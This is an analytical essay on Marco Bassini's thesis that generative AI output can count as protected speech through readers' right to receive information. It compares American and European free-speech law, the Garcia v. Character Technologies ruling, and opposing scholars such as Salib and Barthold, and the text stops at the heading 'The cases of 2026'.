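# Marco Bassini on whether generative AI outputs count as protected speech

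## What does Bassini ask, and what does the law mean by protected speech?

Freedom of expression is primarily a right against the state. Courts developed the law around speakers, writers and publishers, and rarely had to ask whether a person was behind a sentence. Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, have changed that. Marco Bassini, a constitutional lawyer at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, asks whether their output can count as speech under constitutional law when nobody can identify the speaker.

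In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini (2025) argues that AI output can fall within freedom of expression in both American and European law, because people have a right to receive information and because governments deserve distrust when they decide what people may read. He does not think every legal challenge to a restriction on AI output should succeed. A legislature could still forbid defamatory chatbot statements, or keep chatbots out of school examinations, if it justified the rule as it would any other limit on speech.

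Most public worry about chatbots concerns harms such as invented facts, damaged reputations and disinformation, and the usual legal question is who is liable. Bassini thinks the first question is whether chatbot output is speech, because until that is settled nobody can say what a parliament may order an AI company to filter. In copyright, lawyers have traditionally recognized authorship only when the author is human, but Bassini thinks applying that requirement to free speech would frame the problem wrongly.

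Bassini leaves out the user who writes the prompt as a candidate speaker, because users have less power to shape the public sphere. This is a large omission, since some American scholars rest their case for protecting AI output partly on users. *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy post that prints the introduction to an article by Evelyn Mary Aswad, describes a camp that would protect AI output at least through users' rights to receive information and to create their own speech. Bassini discusses only the first of these rights.

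Bassini came to the subject from internet law. He taught at Bocconi University in Milan and at Tuscia University before moving to Tilburg in 2023, according to *Marco Bassini*, a profile on MediaLaws, where he is deputy editor-in-chief. He has also practised as a lawyer, and the European AI Office chose him as one of the experts to draw up the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, according to the University of Fribourg's *Prof. Dr. Marco Bassini*. At Tilburg he leads RetrAIn, a Dutch government-funded project on enforcing constitutional rights in the age of generative AI. The project runs from July 2024 to June 2027, and its researcher is Giovana Figueiredo Peluso Lopes, according to Tilburg University's entry for *Speech without a speaker* (2025).

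The main article appeared online in the *European Constitutional Law Review* on 31 July 2025. Six weeks earlier, Lopes and Bassini had published *Artificial Constitutionalism?* (2025) on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog. They were responding to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case in which the court declined, at an early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment protect generative AI outputs* that the case settled without a definitive answer. Figueiredo Peluso Lopes and Bassini (2025) also published a five-page note, *AI speech as the new frontier of American constitutional exceptionalism*, in *AIRe*, a journal of AI law. They presented the thesis again in Sweden in December 2025, in a talk titled *Generative AI as Speech* (2025).

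### Coverage and protection

Lawyers who say "protected speech" may mean either coverage or protection, and Bassini's argument makes little sense unless the reader separates the two. Something is covered if it falls within freedom of expression, so that the state must justify restricting it. Covered speech is protected against a particular restriction if the state cannot justify that restriction.

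Suppose a chatbot can write an essay on a government's record, and a state school bans chatbots from its exam hall. If the essay is covered speech, the school must justify the ban. The ban would stand because the school wants to know what its pupils can do unaided, and the ban applies regardless of the essay's content. Now suppose the government orders AI companies to withhold any text that criticises the ruling party. The same essay is still covered, but this order would almost certainly be struck down. If the essay were not covered, neither rule would raise a free speech question, and the state could regulate a chatbot's sentences much as it regulates car brakes.

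Saying that free speech protection covers AI outputs therefore commits Bassini to less than it may seem. He also denies that every use of a generative system amounts to speech. But he concedes in the Verfassungsblog post that coverage would in practice restrict legislators' ability to interfere with what language models can and cannot produce. The burden on legislators is heaviest for content that is harmful but lawful, such as much disinformation. They can justify a ban on defamatory output by citing a long-accepted limit to speech, but they would need a different justification to ban output that is misleading but lawful.

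### "Speech" in one text, "everyone" in the other

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply the same prohibition to the states. The clause limits what government may do without specifying whose speech it protects. Justice Antonin Scalia relied on this in *Citizens United* (2010), a case about corporate spending on elections, writing that the text "offers no foothold for excluding any category of speaker".

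European texts first identify who holds the right. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces, gives "everyone" the right to freedom of expression, and Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights uses the same word. Bassini takes Article 10 as his model for Europe because a clause in the Charter keeps its rights consistent with the Convention's and because Article 10 has long influenced EU law.

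The word "everyone" does not easily cover a chatbot. The Strasbourg court has accepted companies, particularly media companies, as holders of the right, but a company, unlike a language model, can bring a case and claim to be a victim of a violation. On this point, the American wording covers a chatbot more easily.

The European wording helps Bassini more on another point, the reader's right to receive information, on which he builds his argument. Article 10 states that freedom of expression includes the freedom to receive information and ideas as well as to impart them. In a later introduction to a journal issue, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Bassini (2026) calls these the passive and active dimensions of the right. The First Amendment doesn't mention receiving information, so American courts had to infer that right from the ban on abridging speech.

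### What a restriction has to survive

American courts first decide whether a restriction on speech is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based restriction limits speech because of what is said, and judges presume it unconstitutional. To survive strict scrutiny, which few laws do, it must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. A content-neutral restriction, such as the examination ban, usually faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and its purpose.

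Whether a law is content-based therefore decides many cases, and it can be hard to tell. Bassini cites the Supreme Court's warning in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) that a neutral purpose will not save a law that discriminates by content on its face. This matters for AI rules because their drafters tend to describe them as product safety measures. A statute that barred chatbots from discussing listed topics would be content-based even if its sponsors sincerely meant it to promote safety.

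Under the second paragraph of Article 10, the Strasbourg court tests every restriction on speech against the same three requirements, in order. First, the restriction must have a legal basis clear enough for people to foresee how it applies to them. An informal instruction from a minister to an AI company would fail this requirement. Second, the restriction must pursue a legitimate aim from a list that includes national security, the prevention of crime, and the reputation and rights of others. Third, it must be necessary in a democratic society, which the court takes to mean that it must answer a pressing social need and be proportionate.

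A law against defamatory chatbot output would easily meet the first two requirements, so the argument would be about necessity. If providers could comply only by refusing to discuss any living person, judges might well find that the law deprived the public of too much information.

Bassini says little about how this test works, but he concludes from it that the Strasbourg court could, in theory, review limits on what generative AI may "say" just as it reviews restrictions on online speech. He also stresses that European law balances expression against other fundamental rights more evenly than American law does, and with less suspicion of the state. Two courts could therefore agree with him about whether AI outputs are covered and still disagree about nearly every restriction they reviewed.

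### Why protect speech from a machine?

Whether a new kind of material deserves coverage depends partly on what free speech is for. Bassini works with four justifications. He calls three of them positive because each is based on a good that speech brings about: it contributes to individual self-fulfilment, is essential to democracy, and advances the search for truth. The fourth, negative justification is that governments are suspect judges of what people may say and hear, whatever good the speech does.

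Bassini thinks none of the positive justifications rules out an AI speaker. He relies on a 2017 article in which the American law professors Toni Massaro, Helen Norton and Margot Kaminski argued that free speech rights for AI speakers would be consistent with all of them. But he expects these justifications to be of limited use for machine output. Self-fulfilment is a clear example, at least if the self in question is supposed to be the language model's. Truth and democracy are easier to apply, since a reader can learn something true, or something useful for voting, from a text that nobody wrote.

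The justification based on suspicion of government does not depend on any theory of AI. A minister who censors text to keep an embarrassing fact from voters has the same motive, and causes them the same loss, whether a journalist or a language model wrote it. Bassini therefore thinks this justification fits an AI-driven society best. He is thinking of illiberal governments that cut off access to content under the guise of fighting disinformation. According to Massaro, Norton and Kaminski, a court that starts from suspicion can also ask whether the government means to target speech, and spend less effort on whether a given activity is speech.

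Bassini reports in a footnote that the same three scholars also identified a weakness in the negative theory. It "offers no meaningful limiting principles" to show when a government may regulate, and it leaves open the question of what speech is. That is a serious gap in a theory of coverage. Governments can also abuse their power over taxes and building permits, but nobody concludes from this that a building permit is speech. Distrust of government is a strong reason to protect AI output once one accepts that it belongs with books and newspapers, but distrust alone doesn't establish that it does.

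### The quarrel over search engines

American lawyers debated many of the same questions about Google a decade before ChatGPT. The debate concerned algorithmic speech, meaning output that software selects or composes, such as search results, autocomplete suggestions, social media feeds and now chatbot answers. Federal courts in Oklahoma in 2003 and Delaware in 2007 had already applied free speech rights to Google's search service. Scholarly debate grew when the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, opened an investigation in 2011 into whether Google was biasing its results. The Commission closed the matter in January 2013, having found no evidence that Google had manipulated its algorithms to skew results unfairly. This left open the constitutional question of whether ordering Google to rank pages differently would have meant regulating a business practice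 or telling a publisher what to print.

Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk argued in 2012 that a search engine resembles a publisher or editor. It sometimes supplies information that the company itself has prepared, it reports what other people's pages contain, and it selects and orders results to give users what will help them most. Newspapers do these things too, and in Volokh and Falk's view the change of technology should make no difference.

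Tim Wu argued in 2013 that courts in practice separate expression from merely functional communication, and that much machine output is functional. Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale had similarly argued in 2008 that a search engine's communications mostly perform a task and seldom assert anything, although they acknowledged that these communications have an "undeniable expressive element".

In 2014, James Grimmelmann argued that a search engine is an advisor, rejecting both the editor and the pipe comparisons. He argued that its results deserve First Amendment protection because they are useful to the person searching, and that their value as the company's self-expression matters little. Of these positions, Grimmelmann's is the closest to the one Bassini later took, because it bases the value of the output on what the user gets from it.

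According to Bassini, only Stuart Benjamin looked beyond search engines to algorithmic decisions in general. Benjamin argued in 2013 that using an algorithm does not turn speech into non-speech, as long as a substantive message reaches a listener who can recognise it as one. This condition is harder to apply to a chatbot's paragraph, which no engineer chose to send, than to a search ranking that engineers designed to favour certain pages.

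### Why Europe hardly had this debate

One of the two main reasons Bassini gives for the European silence is liability law. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 offered online services safe harbours, rules that free a service from liability for content it did not create, on the assumption that their activity was of a "mere technical, automatic and passive nature". A company that called its search results its own editorial speech could therefore have lost its immunity. American companies had also long presented themselves as neutral conduits, and Bassini sees a paradox in conduits claiming speech rights. But they ran less risk, because the equivalent US statute protects a service even when it exercises editorial judgement.

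His other reason is the wording around "everyone", which focuses attention on persons rather than texts. European scholars therefore studied algorithms mainly as a threat to people's expression, for instance when automated moderation removes lawful posts. Few asked whether an algorithm's output might itself be expression.

Autocomplete was the exception, because a search engine that suggests "fraud" after a person's name is not linking to someone else's page. In May 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated such suggestions as the search engine's own content. The court also accepted that they can convey meaning, which left room for constitutional coverage, but it did not extend that coverage to them. France's Court of Cassation decided two autocomplete cases the same year, in February and June, with different results and without examining in any depth whether the suggestions were speech.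 In the February case, it read Article 10 as giving freedom of expression only to individuals, not to legal persons, which is a narrower reading than the Strasbourg court's.

These rulings offer limited guidance, but autocomplete resembles a chatbot more than a list of links does. In a 2020 survey, the legal scholar A.M. Sears classed autocomplete as semi-autonomous production, in which software learns from outside input and returns things its programmers did not expect. Bassini thinks generative AI can fit the same class, since it is still debatable whether such systems are ever fully independent of human input.

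Lawyers on the European side have also taken up the question. Katja de Vries applied Article 10 to AI-generated speech in 2021, four years before Bassini's article. Huq (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Can Its Developer Claim Freedom of Expression?*, starts from the Florida chatbot case and turns to English law, where courts apply Article 10 through the Human Rights Act. Huq's title refers to the developer, the most obvious candidate for the speaker.

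## Why does he start from the listener and not the speaker?

A company can be a speaker. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the US Supreme Court reasoned that the First Amendment protects speech whether the speaker is a person or a corporation, and it took the same view in *Citizens United*. The European Court of Human Rights has heard Article 10 complaints from the *Sunday Times*, the *Financial Times* and the German publisher Axel Springer. The EU's Court of Justice has extended some Charter rights to companies but has not yet ruled on whether they have the right to freedom of expression. So OpenAI could in principle be the speaker of ChatGPT's sentences, but it is difficult to say whether those sentences are OpenAI's.

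A speaker-based rationale has to identify whose speech the output is, because it treats output as speech only if someone with speech rights expresses something through it. Salib (2024) describes American scholars who reason that chatbot output looks so much like speech that it must be somebody's, and who debate only whose it is. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton have suggested that sufficiently complex machines might hold the right themselves, while Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo have suggested the human programmers as the rights holders. Bassini concedes that if there is no such rights holder, opponents of coverage have a possible "killer argument".

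### Why not the programmers?

Treating the programmers as the speakers would be a convenient legal fiction. It would give courts a human speaker if they want one, and it would fit the rule that corporations can speak. But Bassini thinks it might prove pointless, because an AI system infers from data how to produce its output, while ordinary software carries out rules that people wrote. The preamble to the EU's AI Act uses this capacity to infer to distinguish AI from simpler programs. A programmer who writes a bank's automatic overdraft letter knows what it will say, but an engineer who helped train a chatbot has never seen the customer's question, did not compose the answer and could not have predicted it.

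This is a good argument against individual programmers but a weaker one against the company, because AI companies decide what tone their chatbots take and which requests they refuse. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argue that a company and its senior staff may use generative AI to guide the creation of speech in line with their own preferences and ideology. They admit it may be hard to say whether the company's rights extend to output that nobody there could foresee, but they think courts may never need to decide, because users have rights too.

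Courts can also identify an author quickly when they need to hold someone liable for a false statement. Techdirt's *generative ai* page reported in July 2026 that a Munich court had treated Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, as Google's own content. Being liable for words is different from having a right to publish them, but the ruling makes it harder to say that a search for the speaker must fail. Bassini says the search would be uneasy "if not impossible", but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that courts don't need to identify a speaker.

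### The trouble with intent

American courts decide whether conduct counts as speech partly by considering the person's intent. In 1970, a student in Seattle hung a US flag upside down from his window with a peace symbol taped to it. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), the Supreme Court held that this was protected expression. Under the test that lawyers have drawn from the case, the person must intend to convey a particular message, and viewers must be likely to understand it.

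A chatbot's answer easily meets the second condition. For the first, Stuart Benjamin's adaptation of the test requires a substantive message that can be sent and received and that the speaker "chooses to send". Probably no one at an AI company chose to send a particular paragraph about the French Revolution. Bassini repeats Margot Kaminski's objection to Benjamin that an AI system may have no intent of its own and may also fail to express its programmers' intent adequately.

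Other scholars have tried to loosen the requirement. Josh Blackman made coverage a matter of degree, because the more a human interacts with the algorithm, the closer the result comes to something the human created. In their book *Robotica*, Ronald Collins and David Skover dropped intention altogether. They locate free speech in the interaction between robot and receiver, and would cover robotic speech if the receiver finds it meaningful and potentially useful. Their theory gives the speaker almost no role, which brings it close to Bassini's position.

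### The missing user

Bassini sets aside the user, the one person in the exchange who plainly has intentions. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a leaflet against a new road, corrects two paragraphs and puts it through her neighbours' doors. She means to convey a message and the neighbours will understand it, so the leaflet easily meets the *Spence* test. Even *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which insists that intent is essential, accepts that human speech stays protected when the speaker amplifies it with a language model. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson count users' right to speak among their main grounds for covering AI output.

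Bassini leaves out the user as a speaker, though this is the claim his opponents contest least. His reason is that users have less power to shape the public sphere, which is odd in free speech law, since a letter to one friend is speech too. The omission does isolate the hard case, in which someone asks a question and reads an answer that nobody composed. But a court would not have to start there. A real claimant would plead both the right to speak and the right to receive information, and the judge could protect a leaflet the user made with AI without deciding whether the answer is protected.

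### From the writer to the reader

Under a listener-based rationale, freedom of expression covers output because people have a right to receive it, whoever or whatever made it. Bassini takes his central comparison from Kaminski's *Authorship, Disrupted* (2017), in which one government censors a political novel written by an algorithm and another censors one by Tolstoy. In both cases, the reader loses a political novel. On this view, protection depends on "whether the work reads as speech to those who encounter it".

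The American precedents for this are real, but every one of them involved human minds somewhere behind the material.

*Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) arose after the US government refused to admit Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. As a foreigner abroad, Mandel had no First Amendment right to come, but the Supreme Court recognised that the Americans who wanted to hear him had a First Amendment interest. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, relies on the case to show that listeners can hold a right where the speaker holds none. The case does show that, but the listeners lost because the Court accepted the government's stated reason for keeping Mandel out. Mandel was also a person with something to say, as were the dead authors and "foreign propagandists" whom Eugene Volokh cites as other speakers without rights.

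Video games look closer to chatbots. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Bassini adopts Sunstein's reading that the constitutional rights belong to the players, not the games. But the Court's own explanation, which Sunstein quotes in a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024), concerns the games more than the players. The Court said that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world, and that this "suffices to confer First Amendment protection". A chatbot also produces dialogue and responds to its user, so the Court's reasoning may help Bassini more than Sunstein's does. However, studios write and design their games, whereas developers don't write a chatbot's individual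 replies.

Bassini takes from *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court's first internet case, the presumption that content regulation is "more likely to interfere with the free exchange of ideas than to encourage it". Congress had tried to protect minors from indecent material online, and the Court refused to relax its distrust of government just because the medium was new. Bassini also concludes from the early internet cases that using the internet or AI is not in itself an exercise of free speech, and that whether it counts as one depends on the content.

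Bassini concludes that American law offers "solid grounds" for treating AI output as speech. Sunstein is more guarded. He argues that the ban on viewpoint discrimination (rules that favour one side of a dispute) applies to restrictions on AI, and he calls the rights of listeners crucial to that conclusion. But he also calls it "an unanswered question" whether the First Amendment protects people who want to read something from an AI system. The precedents fit Bassini's theory well, but they have not settled that question.

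### Does a listener need speech to listen to?

A right to receive speech seems to require that there be speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* makes this objection by analogy to a falling tree: hearing the crash does not make the tree a speaker or the crash speech. According to *Unsettled Law* (2024), if AI output is not speech, there is no speaker and therefore no receiver, so the government has wide latitude to regulate.

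A falling tree can be heard but isn't speech, so being heard is not enough to make something speech. Kaminski's condition is narrower because it requires the work to read as speech, as a paragraph about land reform does. Governments have not banned falling trees over their meaning, but a ministry that orders chatbots to stay silent about a subject is reacting to the meaning of their output and expects readers to find meaning there too.

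The objection still has some force. If readable meaning were enough to make something speech, freedom of expression would cover a satnav's "turn left" and a glucose monitor's warning, which states regulate as product features. Bassini says that not every use of generative AI amounts to speech, but he gives no test for identifying those that do. Tim Wu attempted one by distinguishing expression from functional communication, but he did so for a speaker-based debate, and a listener-based theory needs its own version.

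Bassini does not want rights for machines, though the title *Speech without a Speaker* may suggest it. In their Verfassungsblog post, he and Giovana Lopes explain the video game ruling as protecting the people who interact with the content, not the content itself, and they extend that reasoning to AI. Sunstein likens giving AI constitutional rights to giving them to a vacuum cleaner or a bar of soap, but he denies that this settles what government may do. If the right belongs to readers, a chatbot cannot invoke it, and nobody has a claim when two AI systems exchange text that no human reads. Bassini causes some of the confusion himself by saying that the usual justifications for free speech do not rule out "AI speakers", a possibility he allows but does not argue for.

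### The reader in Strasbourg

Katja de Vries argued in 2021 that the word "everyone" and the rule that an applicant must be the victim of a violation are both obstacles to a chatbot claiming freedom of expression in Europe. A reader can bring a case, so de Vries looks to the passive side of freedom of expression, and Bassini follows her. His article cites Article 35(3) of the Convention for the victim rule, but this doesn't affect the argument. The rule is in Article 34, while Article 35(3) lists grounds for declaring a complaint inadmissible.

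His best case is *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015). A Turkish criminal court ordered all of YouTube blocked to stop access to ten web pages. Three law professors complained that the block interfered with their right to receive and impart information. The order had not targeted them, but the Strasbourg court accepted them as victims and found a violation of Article 10. A reader can therefore challenge a measure aimed at a service she uses, without waiting for the service to complain.

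People made the videos on YouTube, however, so the judges had no reason to ask whether a reader's right extends to text that nobody wrote. Applying *Cengiz* to ChatGPT is therefore Bassini's inference. It is reasonable because the professors lost access to a source, and the court's blocking cases give weight to the loss of important sources of information. But a government lawyer would argue that YouTube's uploaders had their own Article 10 rights, and that the professors' claim depended on those rights.

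A Turkish case could test the inference. In July 2025 a court in Turkey partially blocked xAI's chatbot Grok over content the court considered insulting to President Erdoğan, to the republic's founder Atatürk and to religious values, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on Woke AI*. A Turkish user of Grok could bring nearly the same complaint as the professors, but about machine-generated text.

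Some national constitutions may suit the argument better than Article 10. Germany's Basic Law gives every person the right to inform himself "without hindrance from generally accessible sources", and a chatbot open to the public looks like such a source. Bassini quotes this clause because German judges have used it in broadcasting law to protect viewers and listeners. He does not apply it to chatbots.

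### A right to be properly informed?

Bassini uses people's right to receive information to restrain the state, but a government could also use that right to justify intervening. It may argue that a right to receive information implies a right to accurate information, and that making AI companies filter out falsehoods serves this right.

The Strasbourg cases offer a little support for this. In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the court referred to the public's right to be "properly informed". In *Manole v. Moldova* (2009), it held that a state with public broadcasting must ensure that viewers and listeners can get "impartial and accurate information" and differing views there. In *Burestop v. France* (2021), it stressed that when people exercise their right of access to official information, what public authorities tell them must be accurate and reliable.

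Bassini reads these cases narrowly. He cites the legal scholar Katie Pentney's observation that later judgments dropped the word "properly", and notes that *Manole* treats the state as guarantor of pluralism in broadcasting. He concludes that a right not to be disinformed exists so far only for information from public authorities, but he describes the wider question as open. His reading of the cases seems right, since a state's duty to run an honest broadcaster, or to answer truthfully about its own files, is very different from a power to correct what others say. American law gives governments much less basis for claiming that power, because the First Amendment restrains the state and does not address the quality of the information people receive.

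### A forbidden massacre and a school examination

China already restricts chatbot output about the past. Draft rules of April 2023, which Sunstein uses as his opening example, would have banned companies from offering prohibited accounts of history. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, has published a warning that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek avoids the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which the army crushed, even in the version released in the West.

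Suppose a legislature in a democracy passed a law forbidding any chatbot offered to the public from discussing the army's killing of protesters in a certain year. Suppose also that a state school banned chatbots from its exam hall.

An American court would call the first law content-based, because nobody can tell whether a chatbot has broken it without reading what the chatbot wrote. As drafted, the law silences both defenders and critics of the army. If it forbade only criticism, it would also be viewpoint-based, which is worse. Either way, the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. It might cite public order, but a ban on every mention of the event, including a bare statement of the date, is far from narrow. The school's ban applies to essays on any subject, whether photosynthesis or the massacre, so it has to meet only the intermediate test and would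 pass easily.

A historian who uses the chatbot could bring the complaint in Strasbourg. The massacre law is a published statute, so it would get further than the YouTube block, which had no proper basis in law. The government would name a legitimate aim, probably the prevention of disorder, and the case would then depend on whether the ban was necessary in a democratic society. The state could argue that the historian has lost very little, because every library still has books on the subject. She would answer that if the books cause no disorder, it is hard to see why there is a pressing need to stop chatbots from discussing the massacre. The school could invoke other pupils' right to fair marks, and its ban lasts only three hours.

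The two systems would reach different results on a third law, one forbidding chatbots to deny that the massacre took place. In the United States, that is viewpoint discrimination and presumptively invalid. The law might survive in Europe, because the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly rejected complaints from convicted Holocaust deniers.

All three results assume that a state imposed the rule. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that applications built on major language models may spread some governments' limits on political criticism to users elsewhere. If a reader in Rotterdam asks DeepSeek about Tiananmen and gets no answer, she loses the same information as the historian, but her own government did not block it, and China is not a party to the Convention.

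## Do American courts and scholars agree with him?

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida had to decide whether a chatbot company could defend itself by invoking its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes. In the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI, whose "Characters" imitate fictional people, celebrities and therapists. Garcia alleged, among other things, that the defendants had supplied a defective product, acted negligently and misled users into believing that the Characters were real.

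The company asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the whole suit. It argued that the output was speech, that users had a right to receive it, and that the First Amendment therefore barred every claim. Bassini would accept much of this reasoning, but not the conclusion that speech covered by the First Amendment is immune from liability. That conclusion has more support in American precedent than it might seem. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors*, the company's lawyers relied on a long line of cases in which courts had dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

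### What Conway decided

In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Conway first considered whether Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. She noted that litigants normally cannot assert other people's rights, but that courts often let sellers do so for their customers. In 1976, for instance, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that barred young men, but not young women of the same age, from buying weak beer. She likewise let Character Technologies assert its users' rights. She added in a footnote that the chatbot itself has no rights, quoting a 1983 appeals decision about a talking cat.

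The company still had to show that its users were receiving speech, and it failed to do so. Its lawyers compared the Characters to figures in video games and to people on social media. Conway replied that protection depends on how a new medium resembles protected ones. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas, and in her view the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

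Conway then turned to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The majority reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, but it did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked how far this reasoning extends. If a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the software carries out a human choice. Barrett left open whether a human being with First Amendment rights has also chosen to exclude a message when the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model works out what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the AI tool's decisions, and said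 she was "not prepared to hold" that it is speech "at this stage".

Barrett's question makes sense when a platform claims its own rights as an editor, because that claim depends on the platform having made a choice. Character Technologies, however, relied on its users' rights. Conway accepted that it could, but then looked for a human choice behind the words, which a listener-based rationale does not require. The company would have had a much better case if she had asked whether users read the output as speech, since Garcia's own complaint alleged that her son had found too much meaning in the text.

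Conway also allowed the product liability claims that concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and the Characters' human mannerisms, but excluded those based on the ideas or expressions in the app. A later court could keep that distinction even if it held that the output is speech.

### How Lopes and Bassini read the ruling

In their Verfassungsblog post, Lopes and Bassini say Conway's order did not rule out that AI output is speech, and they argue that the First Amendment may still cover some, if not all, of it. The words "at this stage" support their reading. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that defence lawyers would take the phrase as an invitation to change her mind at summary judgment, when a judge considers the evidence.

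They are less convincing when they say that Conway simply applied the *Spence* test, which requires that a speaker intend a particular message. She agreed with the company that this requirement comes from cases about conduct, such as displaying a flag. She concluded only that words, too, must be expressive to count as speech. Her reasoning helps Bassini more than his own account of the order does, because a court could find that a text communicates ideas without finding that anybody intended them.

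Other critics supported an immediate appeal, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) and FIRE in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). FIRE warned that early rulings on a new medium can become defaults that last for decades. It also objected that Conway had overlooked other people with rights at stake and the "inherent expressiveness of LLMs". Bassini would agree about the other people, but he wouldn't go as far as inherent expressiveness, because he denies that every output is speech. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that the ruling was mistaken.

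The suit was still pending in September 2025, when Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee. She asked Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children through AI products (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). She said that an adult who had sent her son the same messages would be in prison. The comparison is a good argument for liability, but it doesn't show that the messages were not speech, since the adult would also have been using words. The case later settled, and Conway never returned to the question.

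### No speaker, and a weaker right for the listener

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib accepts Bassini's premise but rejects his conclusion. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston and an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, fears that the First Amendment will block laws against catastrophic uses of AI, such as making pandemic viruses or attacking vital infrastructure. He thinks effective safety laws must restrict AI outputs and take effect well before an output could cause irreversible harm. If outputs are protected speech, such laws face the most demanding constitutional tests, and those that pass may be too narrow to do much good.

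Salib concludes that AI outputs are not protected speech because no one with speech rights is speaking through them. He argues that developers build a system that can express almost anything, including opinions they would reject, so its answers are no more theirs than a child's remarks are her parents'. Users aren't the speakers either, because they want the system to tell them something new. The AI itself has no constitutional rights, and a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, none of whom is speaking.

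But he still gives AI output some First Amendment protection. He distinguishes a core of protected speech from a penumbra of things that help people produce it, such as listening to others or using a theatre or loudspeaker. He argues that AI output belongs in the penumbra because people benefit from reading it and it helps them write. Courts would review restrictions on it under intermediate scrutiny or something weaker, which would give legislators "significant, but not limitless, discretion".

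Salib and Bassini thus agree that the listener has a right but disagree about its strength. *Kleindienst v. Mandel* helps Salib because the listeners lost. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) helps Bassini because the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American addressees, so the foreign senders did not need First Amendment rights of their own.

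Salib's scheme seems weakest against laws that target political content, as the law in *Lamont* did. A ban on chatbots discussing a massacre burdens readers directly, unlike a noise limit on loudspeakers, because its whole purpose is to keep them from learning about the subject. His approach is more attractive when a chatbot gives instructions for making a virus. Bassini would have to show that strict scrutiny allows a rule against those instructions that is broad enough to work.

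### Those who would protect more than he does

In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), Corbin Barthold argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that recognising this is better than letting the government decide what AI may answer. He wrote the essay while at TechFreedom, a technology policy group. By September he had moved to NetChoice, the technology trade association that brought the *Moody* litigation, and he spoke on its behalf at a panel in a congressional office building.

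According to the transcript from NetCaucus (2026), Barthold began with listeners, who he said have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. He then compared AI to a newspaper's ink and paper, arguing that a state would violate the First Amendment by taxing them, even if it censored nothing. He deliberately discussed the companies last, arguing that they make expressive choices when they decide whether a model has a sense of humour or how firmly it should push back when a user is wrong.

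The point about Aristotle is Bassini's argument, and it again relies on a human author. The point about ink answers Salib, who also regards AI as a tool for speech but expects courts to be lenient about regulating tools. The Supreme Court was not lenient in 1983, when it struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that singled out the press. A law that applies only to chatbots and restricts their output would invite the same objection, but a fire code for data centres would not.

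Barthold's argument about the companies would protect much more than Bassini's does. If a chatbot's manner is the company's own expression, then the human mannerisms that Garcia called a design defect arguably are too. A right that belongs to readers protects a company less, because readers can get information from a chatbot that doesn't pretend to be a person.

The other two panellists took positions between Salib's and Barthold's. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) shared Bassini's suspicion of officials who want to control what people read, and called that danger the closest to the First Amendment's core. But she thought that many of the things developers do to create chatbots are not expressive, and that the hard part is working out which ones are. Unlike Bassini, who focuses on outputs, she focuses on design decisions, which would help with a case like *Garcia*,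 where the dispute was mostly about design.

Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) came closest to Bassini's view. She said that robots have no First Amendment rights, and that the rights at stake belong particularly to users trying to understand the world through a chatbot. She added that the First Amendment has always had limits, so the hard questions are what the state may restrict and who in the chain of companies is responsible for harm. This is the same distinction Bassini draws between coverage and protection, though Ruane also counts developers and deployers among those with rights. She was less sure about AI agents that act in the world, for instance by buying the wrong plane ticket.

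### The cases of 2026

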